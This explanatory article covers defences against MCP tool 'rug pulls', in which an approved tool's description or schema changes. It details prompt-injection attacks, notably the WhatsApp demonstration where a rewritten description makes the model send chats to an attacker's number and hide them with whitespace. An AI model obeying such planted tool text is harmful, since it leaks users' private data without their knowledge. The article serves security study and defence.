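# Asking people to re-approve AI agent tools whose definitions change: what key pinning and permission prompts show

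## How an approved tool can change, and what re-approval does

An AI agent is a language model that an application allows to take actions, such as searching a database, sending a message or running a command. It acts by calling tools, which are functions in outside programs, each with a description that the model reads to learn what the function does and how to call it. The common standard for discovering and calling tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. Here, a client is the application that runs the agent, connects it to servers and shows approval prompts to the user, such as Claude Desktop or the code editors Cursor and VS Code. Servers can run on distant machines, but Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* that they are usually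 programs people install on their own computers. Developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026).

The server supplies a tool's description and can replace it at any time, so a user may approve one description and the agent may later work from another. Security researchers call it a rug pull when an attacker offers a harmless tool for approval and makes it harmful afterwards. One proposed defence is re-approval, in which the client records what the user accepted, compares each later version with it, and withholds a changed tool until a person accepts the new version. People disagree about whether such prompts would protect users or train them to approve changes without reading them.

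Designers of older systems faced much the same choice. SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, stores a server's cryptographic key at the first connection and warns the user if the key later differs. HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), a web standard that browsers have since abandoned, let a website tell browsers to refuse any connection that lacked one of its listed keys, and users had no button to override the refusal. Phones and browsers repeatedly ask people whether an app or a site may use the camera, see their location or send notifications.

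### What the client fetches and what the user approves

A client learns what tools a server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a list of tool definitions. Each has a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and the values each may take. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification as revised on 28 July 2026, gives the example of `get_weather`. Its description is "Get current weather information for a location", and its schema has one required text argument, `location`. A definition may also include a display title, icons, a schema for the results, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as that it only reads data.

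The client puts each tool's name, description and input schema in the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the user's request. The model uses this information to choose a tool. Honest servers rely on descriptions to inform the model. For example, the specification suggests that a shopping tool's description should mention that baskets expire after a day, so that the model can take this into account.

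A tool's description can contain any text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, trace a class of attacks to the fact that language models follow instructions, so they tend to obey an order placed in a tool's description. The same is true of the argument descriptions in the input schema. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients and found that five had no static check on the definitions they received.

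Users give consent when they connect a server or enable its tools, and again when the agent is about to call a tool. The specification says that operations "should" have a confirmation prompt and that a human "should" be able to refuse any call, but it requires neither. Huang and colleagues found that Cline and Claude's command-line client display tool descriptions on the configuration page during setup. When the agent is about to make a call, Cline and Claude Desktop show every argument in the approval dialog, but the user has to scroll sideways to read a long one. Several clients also let the user save a standing approval, so that later calls to the same tool go through without a prompt.

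Nothing in the protocol freezes a definition after that. A server's list of tools may change, and a server that has declared support for `list_changed` notifications should then send one to every subscribed client. The notification contains nothing but its own name, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one to find out what changed. A list can change mid-session for good reasons. In the Cursor forum thread *MCP*, a user described servers that reveal most of their tools only after login or after detecting what kind of project is open.

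### The fact-of-the-day attack

Invariant Labs, a security research company, described the MCP rug pull in *MCP Security Notification* on 1 April 2025 and demonstrated one six days later in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. In the demonstration, an agent connects to two servers. One is a genuine WhatsApp server, which lets the agent list chats and send messages. The other belongs to the attacker and offers a single tool, `get_fact_of_the_day`.

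At first the attacker describes the tool in one line as a way to get a random fact of the day. The tool does return a fact, about a computer virus from the 1980s. The user sees nothing wrong and approves it.

The second time the server starts, it keeps the tool's name but replaces the description about facts with instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. The model must change the recipient of every message to a certain phone number, supposedly a "proxy" that forwards messages, and append the user's recent chats, supposedly so that the proxy can verify who is writing. The instructions also claim that the system will crash otherwise and that the user does not need to be told. The client loads the new description into the model's context as it did the old one, without notifying the user of the change.

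From then on, when the user asks the agent to send a message, the model calls the genuine WhatsApp tool with the attacker's number and the chat history in the arguments. It never needs to call the fact-of-the-day tool again. A confirmation dialog appears, but it names a tool the user trusts and shows a bare phone number. The message seems to read "Hi" because a long run of spaces has pushed the stolen chats off the right-hand edge. Running the fact-of-the-day server in an isolated sandbox would not prevent this, because the server only supplies text.

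Invariant Labs ran this attack against Cursor and extracted the chat history. Because the company staged the attack itself, the result is evidence that the attack was possible in 2025, but not of how often criminals use it. A second experiment in the same post suggests that tool descriptions are an especially effective place for an attacker to put instructions. The researchers put similar instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message, which reaches the model as the output of a tool. The attack still worked, but only after they adapted the wording to its context. One explanation they offer is that models give less weight to tool outputs than to tool descriptions.

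### How pinning works

Pinning means storing a key or text that someone has accepted, or its hash, and comparing every later version with it. Invariant Labs recommended pinning in the post of 1 April 2025. Willison, writing two days after the WhatsApp demonstration, was pessimistic about most defences against planted instructions, but he thought clients could prevent this attack by showing users the initial descriptions and alerting them to any change.

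The client first puts the definition into a standard form. MCP messages use JSON, a data format in which the order of fields carries no meaning, so two equivalent definitions can differ as strings of characters. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project built on the July 2026 revision, the developer jkelly-dev1 ran a small test of twenty ways of pinning against eight hostile changes and three harmless ones. A pin on the entire definition as received detected seven of the hostile changes but also raised an alarm at all three harmless ones. Sorting the fields and resolving internal references cut the false alarms to one without reducing detection. Also stripping out invisible characters and surplus spaces removed the last false alarm, but the pin then missed a trick in which hidden characters make a description display in a different order from the one the model reads.

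Next, the client computes a hash of the standard form. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. The same text always gives the same number, and nobody has published a practical way to find two different texts that give the same number. If D₀ is the approved definition, c the operation that puts a definition in standard form, and H the hash function, the client stores H(c(D₀)). Each time it fetches a definition Dₜ, it checks whether H(c(Dₜ)) = H(c(D₀)).

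The stored hash has to be tied to a particular server as well as a particular tool, and the server's reported name is not enough to identify it because a server can report any name. When jkelly-dev1 stored the hash under that name, an impostor that copied the name and the definition inherited the user's approval. Tying the hash to the command that the user's computer runs to start the server made the impostor count as new. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification for a program that sits between agents and servers, calls for a fuller record, with separate hashes for description and schema, the dates on which the tool was first and last seen, and a version counter. To show people what changed, a client must also keep the old text, since it can't be recovered from the hash.

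A server influences how often the client compares its tool definitions with the approved ones. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), the server attaches to its tool list the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. In a simulation by jkelly-dev1, a server set this period to five minutes and changed a tool after the client had come to trust it, while the agent reached a decision point every thirty seconds. A client that respected the five minutes passed nine decision points before it noticed the change. A client that fetched the list every time was never exposed, but made an extra request per call. During the delay, the model still reads the old, approved text, but the server may already behave differently.

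If the hashes differ, the client withholds the tool. MCPProxy is a working proxy that does this, and its documentation, *Tool-Level Quarantine*, describes tools as approved, pending (never approved) or changed. The proxy hashes a tool's name, description and input schema together, and withholds both pending and changed tools. The client must also hide the new definition from the model. If it had blocked calls to the fact-of-the-day tool but still loaded its description, the WhatsApp attack would still have worked.

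Last, the client shows the user the old and new versions and asks whether to accept the change. If the user accepts, the new hash replaces the old one; otherwise the tool stays unavailable. The client's designers decide how to present the question. In Microsoft's draft, any difference in either hash counts as a rug pull of "critical" severity, so a corrected spelling mistake gets the same rating as the WhatsApp attack. A separate part of the draft, however, grades schema changes by how serious they are.

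### What to pin

So far the object of the pin has been "the definition", but designers have several candidates, and each exposes different changes.

A pin on the description alone would have stopped the fact-of-the-day attack, but it would miss a tool that keeps its description and accepts new arguments. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real case from an apparently honest server, Desktop Commander. In version 0.1.34, its tool for running commands accepted a command and a time limit, and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 added an argument called `shell`, which can hold any text and selects the program that interprets the command. Every old call still works, but the agent can now do something that the earlier definition ruled out, which makes this an authority-widening change. A user's rule about safe commands, written with one interpreter in mind, may no longer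 hold. A pin on the input schema would detect the new argument, but it would have missed the WhatsApp attack, where the tool took no arguments before or after the change.

Pinning the entire definition covers both cases and some more unusual ones. For example, a new feature of the July 2026 revision lets a server mark an argument so that the client copies its value into the header of the web request, where intermediate machines on the network can read it. A server can add that mark to a password argument without changing the tool's name or description. In the jkelly-dev1 test, a pin limited to name and description, with the text cleaned up as described above, detected one hostile change in eight. Even the widest pin missed a change involving a schema that refers to a document elsewhere on the web, because someone can edit that document without changing the definition.

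The same developer tried five of these changes on two models, with six trials each, and most made no measurable difference to what the models did. The exception was a schema with an added argument that pointed to an outside address. Claude Opus 5 refused to call the tool in all six trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra called it in all six but left the new argument empty. The test is too small to rank the models, but it is a reason not to rely on the model to catch changes that the pin misses.

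A server's general instructions and code can also change, and both lie outside the tool definition. The model may read the instructions, and the proxy mcp-context-protector pins them along with the tools. To guard against a bad update to a program on their own machine, users can fix the version of the package they install, as Invariant Labs advised, or store a hash of its code. These measures do little against a remote server, whose operator can replace the code without users seeing. They also would not have stopped the fact-of-the-day attack, because the attacker's program contained both descriptions from the start and switched between them on its second launch. Pinning the definition does not detect a change in what a tool does if the text stays the same.

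These pins usually rest on trust on first use, meaning that the client accepts whatever it sees at first contact and flags only later changes. If the first description already contains a hidden instruction, the pin preserves it. jkelly-dev1 writes that a pin "proves UNCHANGED. It never proves SAFE." *ADR-004* (2026), a design document for the company server-management product MCP Hangar, rejects automatic acceptance of the first version as a security risk. Its design requires an administrator to approve that version too.

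### What the standard requires and what clients did in September 2026

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 contains no rule on what a client should do when an approved definition changes. Its published list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) includes a new way to subscribe to change notifications and the freshness times described above, but nothing about asking the user again. The revision does require clients that connect over the web to leave a tool out of the list if its definition misuses the header feature. A proposal, SEP-1766, would make definitions easier to compare by requiring servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool, but it was still open on 1 May 2026 and is not among the changes listed for July.

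Client makers could therefore decide for themselves. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products on 30 September 2026: three software kits for building clients, four finished applications, and one security scanner. They wrote a test server whose `read_file` tool changes mid-session. Its name and description stay the same, but its input schema drops a restriction to a safe folder and gains an argument for a web address. The server announces the change, the client fetches the tool list again, and the researchers attempt a call that only the new schema permits. They ran four of the products against this server, read the source code of a fifth, and had only documentation for the other three.

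| Product | Evidence | When an approved tool's schema widens |
|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript kit | Test and source code | Makes no comparison; sends the widened call |
| MCP Python kit | Test and source code | Sends the widened call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Silent by default; an optional check reports "changed" |
| VS Code (agent mode) | Source code | Approval depends on the tool's name, so it survives |
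| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the list; permission rules match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Could not be determined |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | No warning; it hashed only the description |

None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks for approval again when a tool's definition changes. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor describes no such check, but both are closed programs, and their actual behaviour may differ. Claude Code's may differ too, because it is counted among the six based only on its documentation.

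The "none of six" result covers different kinds of software. Only two of the six, VS Code and Claude Code, are applications in which a person approves tools. The three kits are components, and a developer who builds on one can add a check. The test also did not repeat the WhatsApp attack, because it left the tool's description unchanged. In VS Code and Claude Code, the approval would presumably survive a rewritten description too, since it is attached to the tool's name. The scanner would have detected that change. Invariant Labs launched it in April 2025, and *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) lists rug pulls among its targets. Its maintainers later removed the description check in version 0.4.6.

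The optional check in the Vercel AI SDK comes closest to pinning. In version 7.0.19, Vercel added one function that records a fingerprint of each tool's description, input schema and title, and another that compares later versions with it. Comments in the code, which the security company Socket displays, advise developers to take the first fingerprint when a human has reviewed the tools. Each application's developer decides where to store the fingerprint and whether to block a changed tool, ask the user or just log the change.

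Organisations can also run the check before tool definitions reach their clients, as MCP Hangar and Microsoft's draft do. Dhamsania (2026) reports in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that Microsoft's Azure guidance now recommends that companies offering MCP servers to customers use a central registry that pins tool definitions.

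## The case for asking again at every change

Supporters of re-approval at every change want clients to treat a changed tool definition as a new one, which nobody has approved yet. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A user who approves a tool consents to the definition that the server publishes at that time.
2. A changed definition can give the model new instructions.
3. Only the user, or an organisation acting for the user, can extend the consent to the new definition.
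4. The client should therefore keep the new definition from the model until the user or the organisation accepts it.

### The argument from consent

Christian Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, describes a rug pull in which a tool's description changes after the user approves it. The new description tells the model to read the user's private SSH key and attach it to the next web request. Schneider concludes that the user's consent provides no protection, because the user approved a description that no longer exists.

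This premise fits less well when a client lets users approve a tool by its name alone, because those users never consented to a particular text. Supporters can reply that clients should show the text at the first approval too, as one of the programs described below does.

The WhatsApp attack supports the claim that changed text can instruct the model. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives another example. In it, a tool's description states that the user's computer runs an operating system called Kpyndzkyff, which does not exist, and that every command on it needs a certain prefix. The prefix opens the user's home directory to anyone on the machine. The description includes instructions to add the prefix even when the model answers questions without calling the tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed these instructions.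 A prompt before each tool call comes too late to stop this, so supporters want the user to approve the description before the model reads it.

However, correcting a spelling mistake gives the model no new instruction, so the argument justifies asking at *every* change only if clients can't reliably tell harmless changes from harmful ones. That is plausible for descriptions, where one added sentence can redirect the model. It is less plausible for input schemas, because a program can often check whether a new schema permits calls that the old one didn't.

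Critics can also question whether users need to consent again, since people often trust a supplier rather than a particular text. For example, someone who turns on automatic updates for a phone app accepts whatever the developer releases next. But the phone still limits the app to the permissions its owner has granted, and browsers disable an extension if an update adds a permission, as Ameur and colleagues point out. A tool definition sets no such limit on what the model may do after reading it. The fact-of-the-day tool couldn't send messages, but its new description told the model to use another tool that could. A user who agreed in advance to all of a server's future descriptions would be letting its operator give the agent instructions at any time.

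Software could do some of the checking, but it can't consent on a user's behalf. A filter may detect a hidden instruction to steal a key, but it can't determine whether a particular user wants the agent to choose its own command interpreter, which the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander allowed.

Dan Graves, chief product officer of the security company WitnessAI, said in a ReversingLabs article that the lack of hashes and version pinning is the biggest gap in MCP's security. He said ordinary software distribution had solved the same problem with checksums. Checksums solve only part of the problem here, because they show that a file is the one its publisher released, and in a rug pull the publisher may be the attacker. A hash would still show that the tool's definition had changed, but someone would have to decide whether to accept the change.

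### What careless users still gain

A user who clicks "accept" without reading has hardly consented to the new text. But re-approval has some benefits that don't require every user to be careful.

Re-approval makes silent changes visible, even if most people dismiss the prompt. If the client also stores both versions of the tool's definition and the date of acceptance, an investigator could use them after a theft to find out what text the model had read, and when.

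The attacker also takes a risk by showing the new text to every user of the tool, because any one of them may report it. Suppose each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of recognising and reporting the attack. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, this is 63% for 100 users and more than 99% for 500.

Such a report comes too late for some users. If people see the prompt one after another and *p* is 1%, an average of 99 people will accept the attacker's text before anyone reports it. The others benefit only if the report leads to action before they accept the text too, for example if a registry removes the tool.

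An attacker who operates a remote server could also send the harmful text to one target while everyone else continues to receive the approved version. No other user would then see anything to report. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not address a server that gives different definitions to different clients. They suggest adding a transparency log, a public record against which clients could compare the definitions they receive.

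Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, once pooled users' decisions about tools. According to the documentation for version 0.4.2, users could add the hash of a tool they had approved to a whitelist, and the program also contributed it to a "global whitelist" unless they chose to keep the entry local. Invariant Labs also collected data on how tool descriptions changed over time, for security research. But the global whitelist could spread careless approvals along with careful ones, and the documentation lists no command for reporting a bad change.

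### How mcp-context-protector blocks changes

Trail of Bits applied the argument from consent in mcp-context-protector, which it released in beta on 28 July 2025 and described in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025). The program is a proxy between the client and a server. The client connects to the proxy as it would to an ordinary MCP server, so the program works with any client and any server without changes to either.

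When the user first adds a server, the proxy blocks all of its tools and does not pass their descriptions to the client. The user has to open a command-line program and review the server's general instructions and the descriptions of its tools and their arguments. If the user accepts them, the proxy saves the configuration in a local database and makes the tools available.

What the proxy blocks later depends on what has changed:

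- If the server adds a tool, or changes a tool's description or arguments, the proxy withholds that tool. The tools that the user has already approved keep working.
- If the server's general instructions change, the proxy blocks the entire server. Withholding a single tool would not help here, because the instructions don't belong to any one tool.

If the user in the WhatsApp demonstration had connected to the attacker's server through this proxy, the proxy would have withheld `get_fact_of_the_day` at the second launch. The model would never have read the new instructions, and the genuine WhatsApp server would have kept working. The attack would also have been unusually easy to recognise, because the review would have shown the user instructions for sending messages in the description of a trivia tool.

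The review also shows some text that a terminal window would hide. Terminals treat certain control characters as commands to change colours or move the cursor, and attackers can use them to hide text from the user while the model still reads it. The proxy replaces the character that begins such a command with the letters "ESC", so the user can see the trick. Users can also have a detection program such as Meta's LlamaFirewall assess the new configuration, but they make the decision themselves.

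This procedure takes more effort than clicking a button in a chat window. The extra effort may discourage reflexive approval or lead people to remove the proxy. Trail of Bits reports no user tests that would show which is more likely.

The security blog mbgsec (2025), in a comment also titled *We built the security layer MCP always needed*, liked the program but doubted that developers would adopt it. They would have to set up their servers through the proxy and so could not use the MCP stores that client makers were building. mbgsec also thought chaining several proxies was impractical. Developers limited to one would probably choose a general product that offers monitoring and caching as well as security.

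### Signed versions in ETDI

A pin shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that would also identify who made the change. A tool's provider signs its definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature covers the name, the description, the schemas for inputs and results, a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. Any change to the definition requires a new version number and a new signature.

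In the sample code that Bhatt and colleagues provide, the client responds as follows:

| What the client receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A definition with an invalid signature | Rejects the tool without asking |
| A tool it has not seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Does not ask |
| The approved version number with different content | Logs "tampering" and asks the user |
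| A higher version number | Asks the user |
| A lower version number | Logs a warning and leaves the decision to the client's policy |

The client asks about every new version, even if only the version number has changed. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhatt and colleagues mention new versions when "security-relevant aspects" such as permissions and schemas change. That narrower rule would produce fewer prompts.

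Even when a change is classed as "tampering", the user can still accept the new content. The client has already verified the signature by then, so whoever made the change has the provider's key. That could be a developer who forgot to raise the version number, or someone who stole the key.

Signatures are most useful against an outsider who doesn't have the key but takes over a server or alters a definition on its way to the client. The client rejects the forged definition without the user having to read anything. A client that already knows a provider's public key can also recognise an impostor at first contact, which trust on first use can't do. But if the provider turns malicious or someone steals its key, the harmful version arrives with a valid signature, and the user's decision is the only remaining defence.

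Like other pins, ETDI's basic checks miss a change in what a tool does if its definition stays the same. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of Daily Wallpaper, a tool that sets the desktop background. Weeks after the user approves it, the operator changes the server program so that it also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The tool is still labeled version 1.0.

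The proposed remedy is to put another hash inside the definition. This hash is computed from the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its back end accepts. If the contract changes, the definition changes too, and the client asks again. This would expose an honest provider's changes to the back end, but a dishonest provider could add a hidden search without changing the contract, or keep publishing the old hash.

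ETDI also requires more cooperation than a proxy. Providers have to manage signing keys, which MCP does not require today, and client makers have to build the checks. Trail of Bits thinks ETDI could be a robust solution to some of MCP's problems if enough providers and client makers adopted it, and offers its own proxy for use in the meantime. Bhatt and colleagues list re-approval among the open difficulties because designers would have to balance security against usability.

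### The flaw in Cursor

Cursor's makers adopted re-approval for a related kind of change in July 2025, after researchers at the security company Check Point reported a flaw. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, describe what they found. (The title is the flaw's number in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.)

A Cursor project can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. When a user opened a project with a new entry, Cursor asked for approval once. It stored the approval under the entry's name and did not check later whether the command or its arguments had changed.

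Teams often share project files through a common repository, and anyone who could write to the repository could exploit the flaw. In the demonstration, the attacker added an entry with a harmless command such as `echo`, which only prints text. A colleague opened the project and approved the entry. The attacker then kept the entry's name but replaced its command with one that gave them remote control of the colleague's computer. Cursor ran the new command without another prompt when the colleague next synchronised the project and every time the colleague reopened it.

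Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released a corrected version, 1.3, on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the problem, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggered a prompt and took effect only if the user approved it. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reports a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 for the flaw. Tenable, another security company, reports that attackers had not exploited it before its disclosure.

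This case gives some support to re-approval. Cursor's makers treated a silent change after approval as a security flaw and fixed it by asking again at every change, however small. But the flaw involved a launch command in a file on the user's computer, not a description sent by a server. A new description, unlike a new command, does harm only if the model follows it. Launch commands are also short and probably change less often than tool definitions, so users spend less effort on prompts about them. The case for asking again after even an added space is therefore stronger for launch commands than for descriptions. Charikov and colleagues also did not examine whether users make good decisions when they see the new prompt.

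### Doubts among supporters

Invariant Labs recommended pinning and built it into mcp-scan, but the scanner treated a changed description as a fairly minor finding. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* classes a hidden instruction in a tool description as an "issue", which users should deal with as soon as possible, but a changed description only as a "warning", which they should keep an eye on, although it notes that the change could be a rug pull. If the user whitelisted a tool, the scanner displayed it in green "even if issues are detected", so a hasty approval could hide what the scanner had found in the description.

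The scanner later became Agent Scan, a product of the security company Snyk. Snyk's documentation for version 0.4.5 no longer mentioned the whitelist, and Snyk removed the pinning itself in version 0.4.6. Snyk gave no reason in the documentation it published with that version. It may have found the warnings unhelpful, or it may have had other plans for the product, so the removal is weak evidence about whether pinning works. By May 2026, however, the scanner asked for consent before starting each local server during an interactive scan. It showed the user the server's exact launch command and started the server only if the user agreed, whether or not the command had changed.

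Before it released its proxy, Trail of Bits warned in *Jumping the line* that the person who is supposed to supervise an agent can become a "human-as-the-rubber-stamp". People often consult AI systems about tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they are unlikely to notice a harmful addition to a plausible command. The post still advises clients to alert users or administrators whenever a tool's description changes.

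When Trail of Bits announced the proxy, it warned that users could get too many alerts. A company whose server exposes a large, complex API might update its tools every time the API changes. Users who have to review each update will tire of the alerts, and may then miss signs of an attack or stop using security controls altogether. Where servers change often, Trail of Bits advises organisations to consider having security engineers review the changes centrally instead of relying on each user.

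## The case that repeated prompts become reflexive clicking

Critics of re-approval can accept that a changed tool definition may be dangerous and that nobody has consented to it, but they doubt that a prompt will produce real consent. They argue that someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests will approve a harmful one just as quickly.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" with these prompts, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. One of Huang and colleagues' test attacks likewise relies on people clicking "Approve" without scrolling to the part of the dialog that shows stolen credentials.

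One could conclude that re-approval prompts do little good or, more strongly, that they do harm, because they leave people with less attention for other warnings and annoy some into switching prompts off.

### Why people approve without looking

"Fatigue" loosely covers at least three things: habituation, a sensible decision not to spend effort on prompts, and a tendency to overlook rare events. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

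Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes how users get used to seeing and ignoring the same warning, so a redesigned warning may regain their attention just because it is new.

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found signs of habituation among Google Chrome users. They studied SSL warnings, which a browser shows when it can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. To confirm this, the browser checks the site's certificate, a file used to prove the site's identity. The most common problem, a certificate from an issuer the browser didn't trust, accounted for 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and expired certificates accounted for about 18%. Users overrode 82% of the untrusted-issuer warnings but only 57% of the expired-certificate warnings, and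 they decided faster on the more common warning. This evidence is less direct than that from a field experiment with app permission warnings, because the two SSL warnings differ in more than frequency. An expired certificate may surprise people more, for example, since the site used to work.

People may also have a good reason to skip a prompt. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following the advice burdens them more than the attacks do. Suppose a share *p* of users fall victim to a given attack each year, and each victim loses *H* hours. Advice that lowers the risk by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* · *H* hours a year, so it is worth following only if it takes less time than that. The most it could save is *p* · *H* hours, if it stopped every attack.

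If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack.

Herley applied this to the advice to study web addresses to recognise phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. About 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year. If each victim lost ten hours, the average loss across all users was 2.22 minutes a year. Someone who spent one minute a day reading addresses would spend 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as much.

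Herley found SSL warnings even less useful. He found no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that practically all such errors were false alarms. Phishing sites rarely triggered them because their operators preferred not to use certificates. His conclusion was too strong for later years, since Felt and colleagues cite attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on Google and GitHub users in China in which people did see the warnings.

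The same calculation works for a changed tool definition. Let *b* be the share of changes that are malicious, and let *d* be the probability that a careful reader recognises a malicious one. Reading a change saves *b* · *d* · *H* on average. Suppose, for illustration, that reading takes one minute, that careful readers recognise half of the attacks, and that each attack wastes 40 hours. Reading then saves more time than it takes only if more than one change in 1,200 is malicious.

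An agent with access to a company's source code could do far more than 40 hours' worth of damage, so reading the prompts would be worthwhile even if far fewer changes were malicious. But the employer would bear most of that loss, while the user spends the minute reading. Herley noticed something similar in online banking, where customers gained little from extra care because banks refunded nearly all fraud losses. So it may be in a user's own interest to skip a prompt that the employer would want them to read.

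Herley thought advisers could improve security advice by finding out how many people each attack affects, dropping outdated instructions and ranking the rest, because attending to one warning leaves people with less attention for others. But he suspected that it might be impossible to design worthwhile advice about very rare attacks.

Finally, even people who are trying to find something often miss it if it seldom appears. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task that resembles screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

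Experts make the same mistake. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a later review from Wolfe's laboratory, describes a test in which radiologists read 100 breast scans, half of which showed cancer. The researchers also slipped these scans into a hospital's ordinary work over many months, where only three or four scans in every thousand normally show cancer. There the radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers, more than double the share they missed in the first test.

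The effect seems to grow as targets become rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in which game players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

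Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe's laboratory thinks much of the effect arises because people want stronger evidence before they report a rare target, which also means they raise fewer false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff think that people often see the target just after they have dismissed the image. They gave half of their 20 volunteers a key that reversed the previous answer. Volunteers without the key missed 10% of targets when half of the images contained one and 31% when 2% did. For those with the key, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, a difference that could be chance in so small a group. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people at intervals whether they were thinking about the search or something else, and attribute most of the effect to mind wandering.

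Participants in these experiments looked at pictures for a few seconds rather than reading a tool description, so the percentages don't carry over to tool definitions. The general tendency probably still applies. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

Each of the three mechanisms suggests a different change to the client's design. Changing how the prompt looks may counter habituation for a while, but it won't make reading more worthwhile or attacks less rare. A shorter, clearer prompt takes less effort to read. If Fleck and Mitroff are right, a client could wait a few seconds after the click before loading the new definition, so that users who have second thoughts can cancel. Showing people fewer harmless changes should help with all three.

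### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

The best evidence on how people handle an agent's requests comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). In auto mode, a language model replaces most permission prompts by checking each action the agent wants to take and blocking those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

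Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of a single permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

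The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. Having the testers review every command in addition to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

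Testers also did worse later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, although tiredness could also contribute. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so people who worked through many prompts may also have differed from the rest. But habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking from their own work. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have seen no reason to protect an environment that wasn't theirs.

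That last possibility is serious because it has affected laboratory studies of browser warnings before. Akhawe and Felt describe an experiment by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which most participants clicked through an SSL warning on their bank's website. When asked why, 46% of participants said they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. The catch rate among people working on their own projects could therefore be well above 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that correcting for these problems would be unlikely to reverse the comparison for commands this obvious.

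Willison pointed out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. An earlier version missed 17% of the 52 risky actions from real sessions on which Anthropic tested it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite that work's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the automated check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

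### What users do with their own prompts

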